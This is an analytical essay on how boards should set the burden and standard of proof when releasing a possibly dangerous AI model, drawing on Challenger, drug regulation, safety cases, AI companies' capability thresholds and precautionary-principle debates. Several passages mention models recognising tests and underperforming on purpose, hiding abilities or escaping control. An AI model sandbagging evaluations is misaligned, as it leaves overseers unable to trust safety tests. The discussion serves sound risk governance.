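On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted no launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was for freezing weather. After NASA's managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

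Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a normal flight review required proof that it was safe. Thiokol's vice president of engineering testified that they had tried to prove the booster would fail and couldn't.

The evidence suggested that cold made O-ring damage more likely. The commission counted 20 flights at 66°F or above, three of which had heat damage to the O-rings, and four colder flights, all of which had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is about 0.3%. The pattern was hard to see the night before the launch because the participants compared only the flights with damage, one of which had taken place at 75°F. Even the full comparison would not have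 proved that the seals would fail the next morning, and nobody could show that they would hold, since no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. With evidence like that, the decision depends on whether supporters have to prove the shuttle safe or objectors have to prove it dangerous.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that the managers had knowingly broken their own rules under pressure to launch. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to regard some O-ring damage as an acceptable risk over several years, and that the managers applied their usual demand for quantitative data that evening. The engineers' case did badly by that standard because it rested partly on what they had seen when they inspected earlier boosters, and because it contradicted Thiokol's earlier assurances.

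The two accounts suggest different remedies. A written rule might have stopped the managers if they reversed the burden of proof that night, but it might not have if Vaughan is right, because the people involved believed they were following the rules. A board would also have to say that a specific, well-explained concern counts against release even if nobody has numbers for it yet. It should be wary of a good record. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in a passage that *Affirmative safety* quotes that earlier flights had survived the O-ring damage, but this didn't guarantee that the next one would unless engineers fully understood the fault.

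### Deriving the standard from the cost of errors

To set the standard, a board can compare what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and s the probability that the model is safe enough to release. Releasing the model has an expected cost of (1 − s) × M, because the board pays M if the model turns out to be dangerous. Holding it has an expected cost of s × F. Releasing is at least as good as holding when (1 − s) × M is no greater than s × F, which rearranges to:

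release only if s ≥ M / (M + F)

In the running case, we take "safe enough" to mean that the lower-risk group is right, and we assume for now that the board can choose only between full release and hold. Hold is worth zero. The loss from a miss is 4, because full release is worth −4 if the higher-risk group is right. A false alarm forgoes the 0.9 that full release is worth if the lower-risk group is right. The standard of proof is therefore 4 / (4 + 0.9), or 81.6%.

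If M and F were equal, the standard would be 50%. Civil courts in many countries use roughly this standard, which makes sense if a wrong judgment is equally bad for either party. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and a ratio of ten to one gives a standard of 91%. A board that released the model at 60% confidence in the lower-risk group, because that group was "probably right", would lose an average of $1.06bn.

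The board also needs to specify that the 81.6% is its required confidence that the lower-risk group is right. In that calculation, M is the $4bn expected loss under the higher-risk estimate, not the $100bn of damage if the harm happens. If the board instead asked how sure it had to be that no severe harm would occur within the year, the answer would be 99%, since full release ends at either +1 or −99. The two figures express the same standard, because 81.6% confidence in the lower-risk group gives an average probability of harm of 1%. A manager who said "we are 90% confident that the model is safe" would meet the standard if "safe" meant that the lower-risk group was right, but not if it meant that no severe harm would occur within the year.

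Once the board can also choose limited release, each comparison has its own standard:

| Choice | Cost of a miss ($bn) | Cost of a false alarm ($bn) | Confidence needed in the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release rather than hold | 0.2 | 0.29 | 40.8% |
| Full release rather than hold | 4 | 0.9 | 81.6% |
| Full release rather than limited release | 3.8 | 0.61 | 86.2% |

The figures of 40.8% and 86.2% are 100% minus the thresholds for weighted averaging. The calculation is equivalent, but in this form the directors can simply vote on whether the evidence has reached a stated level. A board should also set different standards for different kinds of release, because a safety argument too weak for full release may be good enough for limited release.

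Who bears the burden of proof matters mainly when directors cannot put a number on their confidence, or when that number is close to the standard. Otherwise, requiring management to show at least 81.6% confidence that the lower-risk group is right has the same effect as letting objectors stop the release by showing more than 18.4% confidence that the higher-risk group is right.

Managers can influence the standard of proof as well as the evidence. If they persuade the board that full release would bring $2bn instead of $1bn, M falls to 3, F rises to 1.9 and the standard drops to 61.2%. The board should therefore require them to support their forecast of the benefits as carefully as their claims about safety.

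### Error thresholds in drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors and have much more data. US regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines whether a single threshold suits every disease.

Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The three researchers estimated how bad each error would be from a 2010 study of death and disability in the United States. They assumed that, before the trial, a drug was as likely to work as not. They then searched for the combination of trial size and error threshold that minimized total expected harm to patients, both during the trial and afterwards.

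For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The conventional threshold was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The researchers made the same calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

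These percentages describe how often ineffective drugs pass, not how likely a drug that passes is to be effective. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work and a trial detects 90% of those. About 97% of the drugs that pass are effective if the threshold is 2.5%, but only about 78% are if it is 25%. A board told that a safety test "misses only 5% of dangerous models" could similarly conclude, wrongly, that a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

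Boards can learn from drug regulation that the right standard of proof depends on what people lose while they wait. A model that would speed up treatment during an epidemic should face a lower standard than an equally risky one that writes advertisements. The comparison is limited, though, because a drug's side effects fall mostly on patients who hoped to benefit from it, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who never used it. A board also has only one model and no trial of the harm it most fears, while drug regulators can watch hundreds of patients take a drug before they decide.

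### How a safety case places the burden on the developer

Management can try to meet its burden of proof with a safety case, the structured argument that some board briefings already include. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the model meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the decision-makers, such as a board, receive both the case and the review. The decision-makers assume that the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise.

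The developer has to explain why its test results imply safety, which is more demanding than just presenting good results. In the running case, management might claim that full release has less than a 1% chance of causing severe harm within a year. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and cite the model's low scores on tests of those abilities as evidence. The higher-risk group could then say exactly which step it disputes, so the directors would know what to examine. For example, the group might accept the scores but deny that they show a lack of ability, since a model could recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

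The scope of a safety case matters just as much. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the case covers a model open to anyone with a free online account and includes a margin for one year of expected improvements in how people use it. Once developments exceed that margin, the company has to write a new case. Similarly, a safety case for limited release would not support full release, even if the model had not changed.

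The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their own policies. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there are few empirical studies of how well they work.

### Whether anyone can prove that a model is safe

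Nobody can prove that a model will never do serious harm, so a rule that demands proof of safety is usually understood to require less than certainty. Feakins and colleagues point out that some risk of a radiological spill always remains at a nuclear plant, and that the people responsible must decide how much to tolerate. British safety regulation requires them to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop once a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The board in the running case likewise needs only 81.6% confidence in the lower-risk group.

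Even a modest standard of proof can be hard to meet. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk of severe harm is below 1%, a board would need about 300 similar models to spend a year on the market without causing such harm. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000.

Tests before release can help only if a dangerous model would probably fail them. Suppose the directors start out evenly split between the two groups. To become 81.6% confident that the lower-risk group is right, they need evidence that is about 4.4 times as likely if that group is right as if the other is. If a clean result has a 95% chance under the lower-risk theory and an 80% chance under the higher-risk theory, it is only 1.19 times as likely under the lower-risk theory. Nine clean results would be enough to reach 4.4 if the tests were independent. But a dangerous model that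 could pass one test could probably pass the other eight, so the extra results might add almost nothing.

For the most capable models, management may therefore be unable to meet the standard with current methods. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. This is a serious drawback of the rule and a reason to develop a good test, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. If the board has estimated M and F sensibly and the evidence falls short, holding back the model is the better choice on the board's own figures.

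The argument changes if someone believes the worst outcome would be infinitely bad. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would then dominate the assessment, and they suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle as a solution. That principle doesn't help much, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing it further can be grossly disproportionate. The board has to put a finite value on the harm before it can use either that principle or the error-cost formula.

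### One-sided safety cases

People who have to argue that something is safe may stop looking for ways it is not. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, had treated the work largely as paperwork, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

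Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, has argued that safety cases have a general weakness because engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways the system could cause harm. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases for AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

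Feakins and colleagues reply that these are faults of badly made safety cases. Engineers start a proper one early in development by searching for hazards, and they keep it up to date until the system is retired. They criticise AI researchers for describing safety cases mainly as documents for release. Aircraft engines, they note, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not simply because test planes don't crash. This is a reasonable answer, but the Nimrod's owners also had rules for preparing safety cases. A board that receives its first draft a week before launch should assume that management wrote it to justify a decision already made.

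Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues say that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They also object to a later proposal for AI companies to review a risk case alongside the safety case, partly because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. That history is a weak reason for a board to do without an opposing document. When experts disagree, the group that rates the risk higher already exists and knows the model, so it can write the strongest case against release. The directors should receive that case unedited, because otherwise management would be summarising the objections to its own argument.

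### The "cannot rule out" rule

AI companies have a rule for cases where they can prove neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. They define thresholds of dangerous ability in advance and treat a model as having reached a threshold unless they can rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is below the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for requiring them. That threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related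 tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic continued testing after the release and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. Before the release, it also had to determine that the model did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said he could not be sure of the danger but that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then put one of its GPT-5 models in the same category for the same reason.

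OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how the rule works. The company used past cyberattacks to identify three skills that an attacker needs to cause severe harm: finding exploitable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test for each. All three tests are easier than real attacks (for example, the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the model), so a model could pass them without being able to break into a well-protected target. OpenAI therefore treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level and treated it as though it had.

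Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, because nobody can rule out anything completely. In practice, the company decides how much doubt is enough when it chooses the tests and the pass marks. Small differences may then matter. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for the High level, yet the two models scored 87% and 90% on the test that OpenAI links to consistency. A low score also rules out the ability only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI partly addresses this by counting refusals as successes in its biology tests, but that would not catch a model that deliberately gave wrong answers.

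Statements about a model can also blur the difference between "has reached the level" and "might have." Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, but also quoted Altman as calling it the first model that "hits" High. A director who heard only Altman's statement would think the experts had settled the question.

### Safeguards instead of a ban

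These classifications triggered safeguards, but none stopped a release. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, separates the decision to classify a model from the decision to release it. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it "out of an abundance of caution". If too much risk remains after the safeguards, the company must add more safeguards or not release the model.

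OpenAI treated whether Astra, its model with strong hacking abilities, had crossed a danger threshold as a separate question from whether to release it. On August 7, 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. Because of this doubt, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI believed that Astra was at the Critical level, but also that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

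The running case shows why a company might reasonably set such a low bar for requiring safeguards. Suppose safeguards would cost $200m of the benefit of full release and cut the probability of severe harm by 90%. Full release with safeguards is then worth $790m if the lower-risk group is right and $300m if the higher-risk group is right. Leaving the safeguards out would gain $110m if the lower-risk group is right but lose $4.3bn if the higher-risk group is. Under the error-cost formula, the board should leave them out only if it is at least 97.5% confident in the lower-risk group, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by ruling something out.

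Once the board requires the safeguards, it no longer needs to know which group is right, because on either group's estimate, full release with them is worth more than limited release or hold. But this depends on both groups accepting that the safeguards work. If the higher-risk group thinks they would only halve the risk, full release is worth −1.7 on its estimate, and the board again needs to know which group is right. On that estimate, the safeguards would have to cut the risk by at least 84% for release to be better than hold.

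It is hard to show that a model's safeguards work. OpenAI reported that in tests of attempts to get round Astra's safety training, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The refusal rate doesn't measure how much the risk falls, partly because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI has other layers of protection, including monitors that can stop a task, but a board can't tell how much lower from the refusal rate alone.

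Outsiders may not even know whether a safeguard is in place. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that its own policy required for a High model, and added that nobody outside could have checked such a claim anyway. A board has better access and should use it. If it presumes danger when experts disagree about a model's abilities but accepts management's word about the safeguards, it gives up most of the protection that the presumption offers. Management should have to prove to the same standard that the safeguards work.

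Safeguards also produce false alarms. OpenAI warned in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic likewise expected its filters to block some harmless requests. These disruptions usually do much less harm than withholding a model, but a company that adds safeguards whenever it has any doubt will cause them often.

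Another weakness of the rule is that a company can apply it only after it has test results, when the model already exists and staff may be using it. OpenAI had to pause some of its internal work with Astra for this reason. On November 30, 2026, the company proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. To pass the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. A board that adopted this idea would ask for the evidence before it approved training a more capable model, when stopping would cost less and nobody would yet have a launch date to defend.

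## Precautionary rules and rules that allow release unless harm is shown

A precautionary rule permits or requires protective action before anyone has proven harm. The "cannot rule out" rule that AI companies apply to dangerous abilities is one example, but most such rules come from environmental policy, where governments often have to decide about a chemical before scientists agree on what it does. A proceed-unless-shown-harmful rule does the opposite, allowing a release until someone shows that the model is dangerous enough to stop it. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence clearly shows that a model is safe or dangerous. They differ when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is when experts still disagree after sharing what they know.

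### Harm, evidence and action

A precautionary rule has three parts, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the harm condition (what kind of harm triggers the rule), the knowledge condition (how much evidence of that harm is enough) and the recommended precaution (what must then happen). A board's rule might be: "If an expert can describe a plausible way for the model to cause more than $10bn of damage, the company may not release it to the general public." Small changes to the wording can matter a great deal. If the board required a demonstration in a test instead of a plausible description, a model that hid its abilities from testers would never trigger the rule.

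The economist Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a Lancaster University working paper, that the precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. He traces the idea to 1970s West Germany, which was dealing with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

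People call this the weak form because it only forbids a government from ignoring a threat on the grounds that scientists aren't certain of it. The government may still decide that the protection costs too much. Principle 15 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who has the burden of proof. A board that averages its experts' estimates complies, since averaging doesn't require certainty. At w = 20%, for example, the board chooses limited release even though it thinks the lower-risk group is probably right.

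The best-known strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network held a conference at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. All 32 participants, who included scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, signed a statement that applies to any threat of harm to human health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. It calls for precautionary measures even if some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically", doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the running case this rule would apply whichever group was right, because even a 0.1% chance of severe harm is a threat. But the statement doesn't specify which measures to take, so adding safeguards, limiting the release and holding the model would all qualify.

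Some advocates have gone further. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that the principle requires governments to prevent a risky activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, taken literally, this requires 100% certainty, which is more than a criminal conviction requires.

| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence needed | Action |
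|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty, otherwise unspecified | Cost-effective prevention |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even with gaps in the science | Unspecified precautionary measures |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | A risk of uncertain size or likelihood | A ban until science shows there will be no damage |

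The philosophers Carter and Peterson explain that the precautionary principle, read as a decision rule, states the conditions under which a rational person must act. They cite the European Union's treaty as an example of an unhelpfully vague version. A board needs a decision rule, so if it adopts the Rio or Wingspread wording, it still has to specify whatever that wording leaves open.

### The case for allowing release by default

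Supporters of precaution wrote the Wingspread statement because they thought existing practice was the reverse of precaution. A precaution handbook in an appendix published by California's environmental protection agency (CalEPA, 2003) criticizes the fact that the public usually has to prove a substance dangerous while its makers are "considered innocent until proven guilty".

Others defend that practice. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", wrote in 2016 that society should generally permit experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In his view, "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, applied this view to AI in 2019, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete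 benefits.

There is a reasonable argument for Thierer's rule. People who would have gained from an unreleased product rarely know it and so rarely complain, whereas the victims of a bad product are easy to identify. Officials and directors therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious. Ordinary use also shows developers faults that no test would have revealed. But the rule depends on someone being able to fix the problem afterwards, which is usually possible with a faulty app but much less obviously possible when a model has helped someone release a pathogen.

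European companies have promoted a milder idea, the innovation principle, since 2013. It asks EU institutions to ensure that they have "fully assessed and addressed" the impact on innovation whenever they consider a new policy. Critics see this as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle. Kaivanto thinks whether they are right depends on what "addressed" means. If it means counting the benefits people lose when a regulator blocks something harmless, the principle is compatible with Rio's weak form, because a careful decision-maker should count the harm from wrongly blocking something as well as from wrongly allowing it. If it means preventing every negative impact on innovation, the principle becomes the mirror image of Blackwelder's rule. The European Commission's version is closer to the first reading, since the Commission promises to take the effect on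 innovation into account when it prepares new initiatives.

A board could adopt the mild version by requiring an estimate of what users would lose in every proposal to withhold a model. The estimate would be useful in a briefing, but the board would still need a way to decide if the experts continued to disagree.

### What the two rules cost in the running case

Suppose a precautionary rule allows full release only if the board is at least 95% confident that the lower-risk group is right, and a proceed-unless-shown-harmful rule stops it only if the board is at least 90% confident that the higher-risk group is right. If the board can only choose between full release and hold, the rules lead to opposite decisions whenever w, the board's confidence that the higher-risk group is right, is between 5% and 90%.

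The proceed-unless-shown-harmful rule still permits full release at w = 89%, where the expected loss is about $3.5bn. The precautionary rule blocks full release at w = 10%, where the expected gain is $0.41bn. Both are mistakes, but the first costs more than eight times as much.

The board should switch from full release to hold at w = 18.4%, according to the error-cost formula. The precautionary rule is therefore wrong when w is between 5% and 18.4%, and the rule that allows release unless harm is shown is wrong when w is between 18.4% and 90%. If every value of w were equally likely, the precautionary rule would cost the board an average of $44m more than the best decision, and the other rule $1.26bn more.

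A different benefit could reverse this result. If full release were worth about $4.5bn instead of $1bn, stopping it at 90% confidence in danger would be almost exactly right, and the precautionary rule would give up about $3.9bn at w = 10%. The 95% rule would be right for a benefit of about $345m. A board that writes either percentage into its policy therefore assumes a ratio of benefit to harm, and it should check whether the model it is considering has a ratio close to that.

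Precaution also costs less if the board bars only full release. At w = 10%, limited release is worth $241m, so a board that allows it gives up $169m instead of the $410m it would lose by barring all release.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. Banning a drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. If any threat to health triggers the principle, it forbids both approving the drug and banning it.

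A board would soon find that, under the Wingspread wording, a director could object to releasing a model, withholding it or limiting its release. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could help criminals break into hospital computer systems. If the company withholds it, hospitals may keep flaws that the model would have found, and criminals may find those flaws another way. Limited release carries some of both risks. Both are threats to human health, and scientists have not fully established the size of either.

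Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they care more about losing what they have than about missing out on something new. A board whose members have just read about a cyberattack will probably see release as the risky choice. After months of headlines about a competitor's medical discoveries, it may see delay as the risky choice instead.

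Sunstein's objection does not affect the weak form, which requires no particular action. It is also compatible with a narrower rule, and he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Defenders of stronger precaution have tried to define more exactly which cases such a rule should cover.

### Gardiner's conditions for following the worst case

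*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, starts from the complaint that nobody is quite sure what the precautionary principle means. Gardiner proposes applying the worst-case rule only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that a critic cannot block a decision by inventing a disaster.

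These conditions answer Sunstein's objection in cases where only one option has a tolerable worst outcome. At worst, holding back a slightly better chatbot would disappoint some customers. If releasing it carried a realistic chance of catastrophe, the worst-case rule would favour holding it back, and nobody could plausibly say that the rule also forbade doing so.

Most decisions about powerful models meet these conditions only in part. The outcomes of release may well be unacceptable. Whether the condition about probabilities is met is debatable, because the experts have given numbers but the board may have no reliable way to choose between them. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because AI companies justify their most capable models by benefits such as new cancer drugs, and patients waiting for those drugs care a great deal about them. Gardiner's rule therefore best fits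 models with modest benefits, which a board would find easiest to hold back anyway.

The worst outcome of a hold must also be tolerable. In the running case, a hold is worth zero by assumption, but a real company may keep using a held model internally. If the fear is that the model will escape human control, the worst outcome of holding it could be as bad as that of releasing it. The board would have to restrict internal use before it could use the worst-case rule to choose between the two options.

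*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner found a core. Using examples from navigation, it argues that a handful of different precautionary practices match people's intuitions better than his single principle, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong. A ship's crew may keep a lookout, slow down in fog and stay well clear of rocks, and none of these is obviously a stronger form of another. This gives a board a reason to choose specific measures for specific dangers before it argues about how precautionary to be.

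Another philosopher, Lara Buchak, questions the condition about probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from risk-avoidance, her term for giving more weight to worse outcomes even when their exact probabilities are known. She thinks risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. On this view, a board could be cautious even if its experts all agreed.

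The effect is easy to calculate. In one example from Buchak's wider theory, the decision-maker starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability:

value = worst outcome + (probability of avoiding it)² × (best outcome − worst outcome)

If all the experts put the risk at 0.7%, full release has an expected value of $0.3bn and is the best option. Under the squared formula, full release is worth −99 + 0.993² × 100, or about −$0.4bn, and limited release is worth $0.16bn, so limited release becomes the best option. Squaring roughly halves the board's risk cut-offs, from 0.78% to 0.39% for full release and from 3% to 1.5% for any release. The squared formula is considerably more moderate than the worst-case rule because a very small risk still has only a small effect.

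### Steel's tests of consistency and proportionality

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), keeps the general principle that uncertainty is no reason for inaction against a serious threat, but lets the details depend on the case. He requires a precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires decision-makers to prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

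A rule that forbids any option with a conceivable chance of causing $10bn of damage would forbid full release. It would probably also forbid holding the model, since someone can always conceive of a disaster that the model might have prevented. The rule would then fail the consistency test, as Sunstein would expect. A board could repair it by requiring more evidence, forbidding an option only if a qualified group of experts gives it at least a 1% chance of causing that much damage. In the running case, the higher-risk group gives full release a 5% chance and limited release a 0.5% chance, and the chance under hold is zero. The repaired rule therefore forbids only full release. Limited release and hold are both consistent precautions, and efficiency favours limited release because users lose less.

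So AI release can meet Steel's conditions, as long as the board applies the same standard of evidence to the harms of releasing a model and of holding it back. Managers who want to launch may say that a delay could lead to thousands of deaths. The board should ask the same questions about that claim as about the higher-risk group's estimate, such as how the deaths would happen and what patients would do in the meantime.

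The weakness of Steel's tests is that many rules pass them. If the threshold were 0.4% instead of 1%, the board's rule would also forbid limited release and would still be consistent. The tests can show that a rule is badly made, but to choose among several well-made rules, the board needs some estimate of how bad each kind of error would be.

### When to ban, wait or permit

Kaivanto brings those costs back in with signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy measurement justifies action. A regulator tests a new product and gets a score. Harmful products tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator should set its cut-off according to the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

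R = (probability of harmless × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of harmful × cost of a miss)

The regulator should intervene if the score is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one. If R is so small that practically any score would justify intervention, the regulator should ban the product now. If R is so large that practically no score would justify it, the regulator should permit the product now. Otherwise, the score could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto identifies the immediate ban with the weak precautionary principle and the immediate permission with the weak innovation principle, which on this account are two results of the same calculation.

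How extreme R must be depends on the quality of the test. The table below applies the model to the running case, where the options are full release and hold, a false alarm costs $0.9bn and a miss costs $4bn. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and treats a test as not worth waiting for if, whichever group is right, it has less than a 0.3% chance of changing the decision.

| Chance that a dangerous model scores higher than a safe one | Permit now if w is below | Ban now if w is above |
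|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 56% | 11% | 28% |
| 76% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 92% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

The board should nearly always wait for the result of a good test before it decides. A worthless test gives it no reason to wait, and the decision model then reduces to the error-cost formula. These figures leave out the downsides of waiting, so they make it look somewhat better than it is.

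The table also helps explain why disputes about mechanism are so bitter. People who think a model can fool its testers believe they are in the top row, where the only choices are to ban or to permit. Their colleagues who trust the tests think it is sensible to wait for another result. Kaivanto similarly argues that if the public stops trusting science, each interest group falls back on its own view of the costs, and one side demands a ban while the other wants no restrictions.

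He also explains why people need a precautionary principle. Scientists conventionally allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, however bad a miss would be, and the principle corrects for this when a miss would be terrible. He writes that scientists and policymakers would not need the principle if they all weighed outcomes by both probability and severity. A board that already does this gains little by adding a general precautionary principle, and may count the same danger twice.

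Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing groups will dispute every number in the model. It also requires someone to list the costs of both errors, which he thinks is impossible for general-purpose AI models because their uses are so varied. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, for specific applications of AI but not for the general models they are built on. The same objection applies to the running case, because its $100bn stands for a list of possible harms that nobody could complete. A board should therefore rerun the calculation with several figures and see whether the decision changes.

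### A review of alleged false alarms

If precaution usually turned out to be unnecessary, that would be a good argument for permitting things by default. Hansen and Tickner studied this question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as unnecessary regulation, and checked each one against reviews by scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization.

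A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, including acid rain, the evidence showed a real risk. In another third, including mobile phones, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The rest included scares that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, and cases in which critics had considered only one of several risks.

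The swine flu campaign of 1976 did the most human harm of the four. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford's advisers feared another pandemic the following winter, and he decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. No pandemic occurred. The federal government spent over $100m on the campaign and another $83m on compensation.

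One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed this. Some officials considered it during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. The campaign also illustrates Sunstein's problem, since people could defend either mass vaccination or caution about injecting 200 million people as the precautionary choice.

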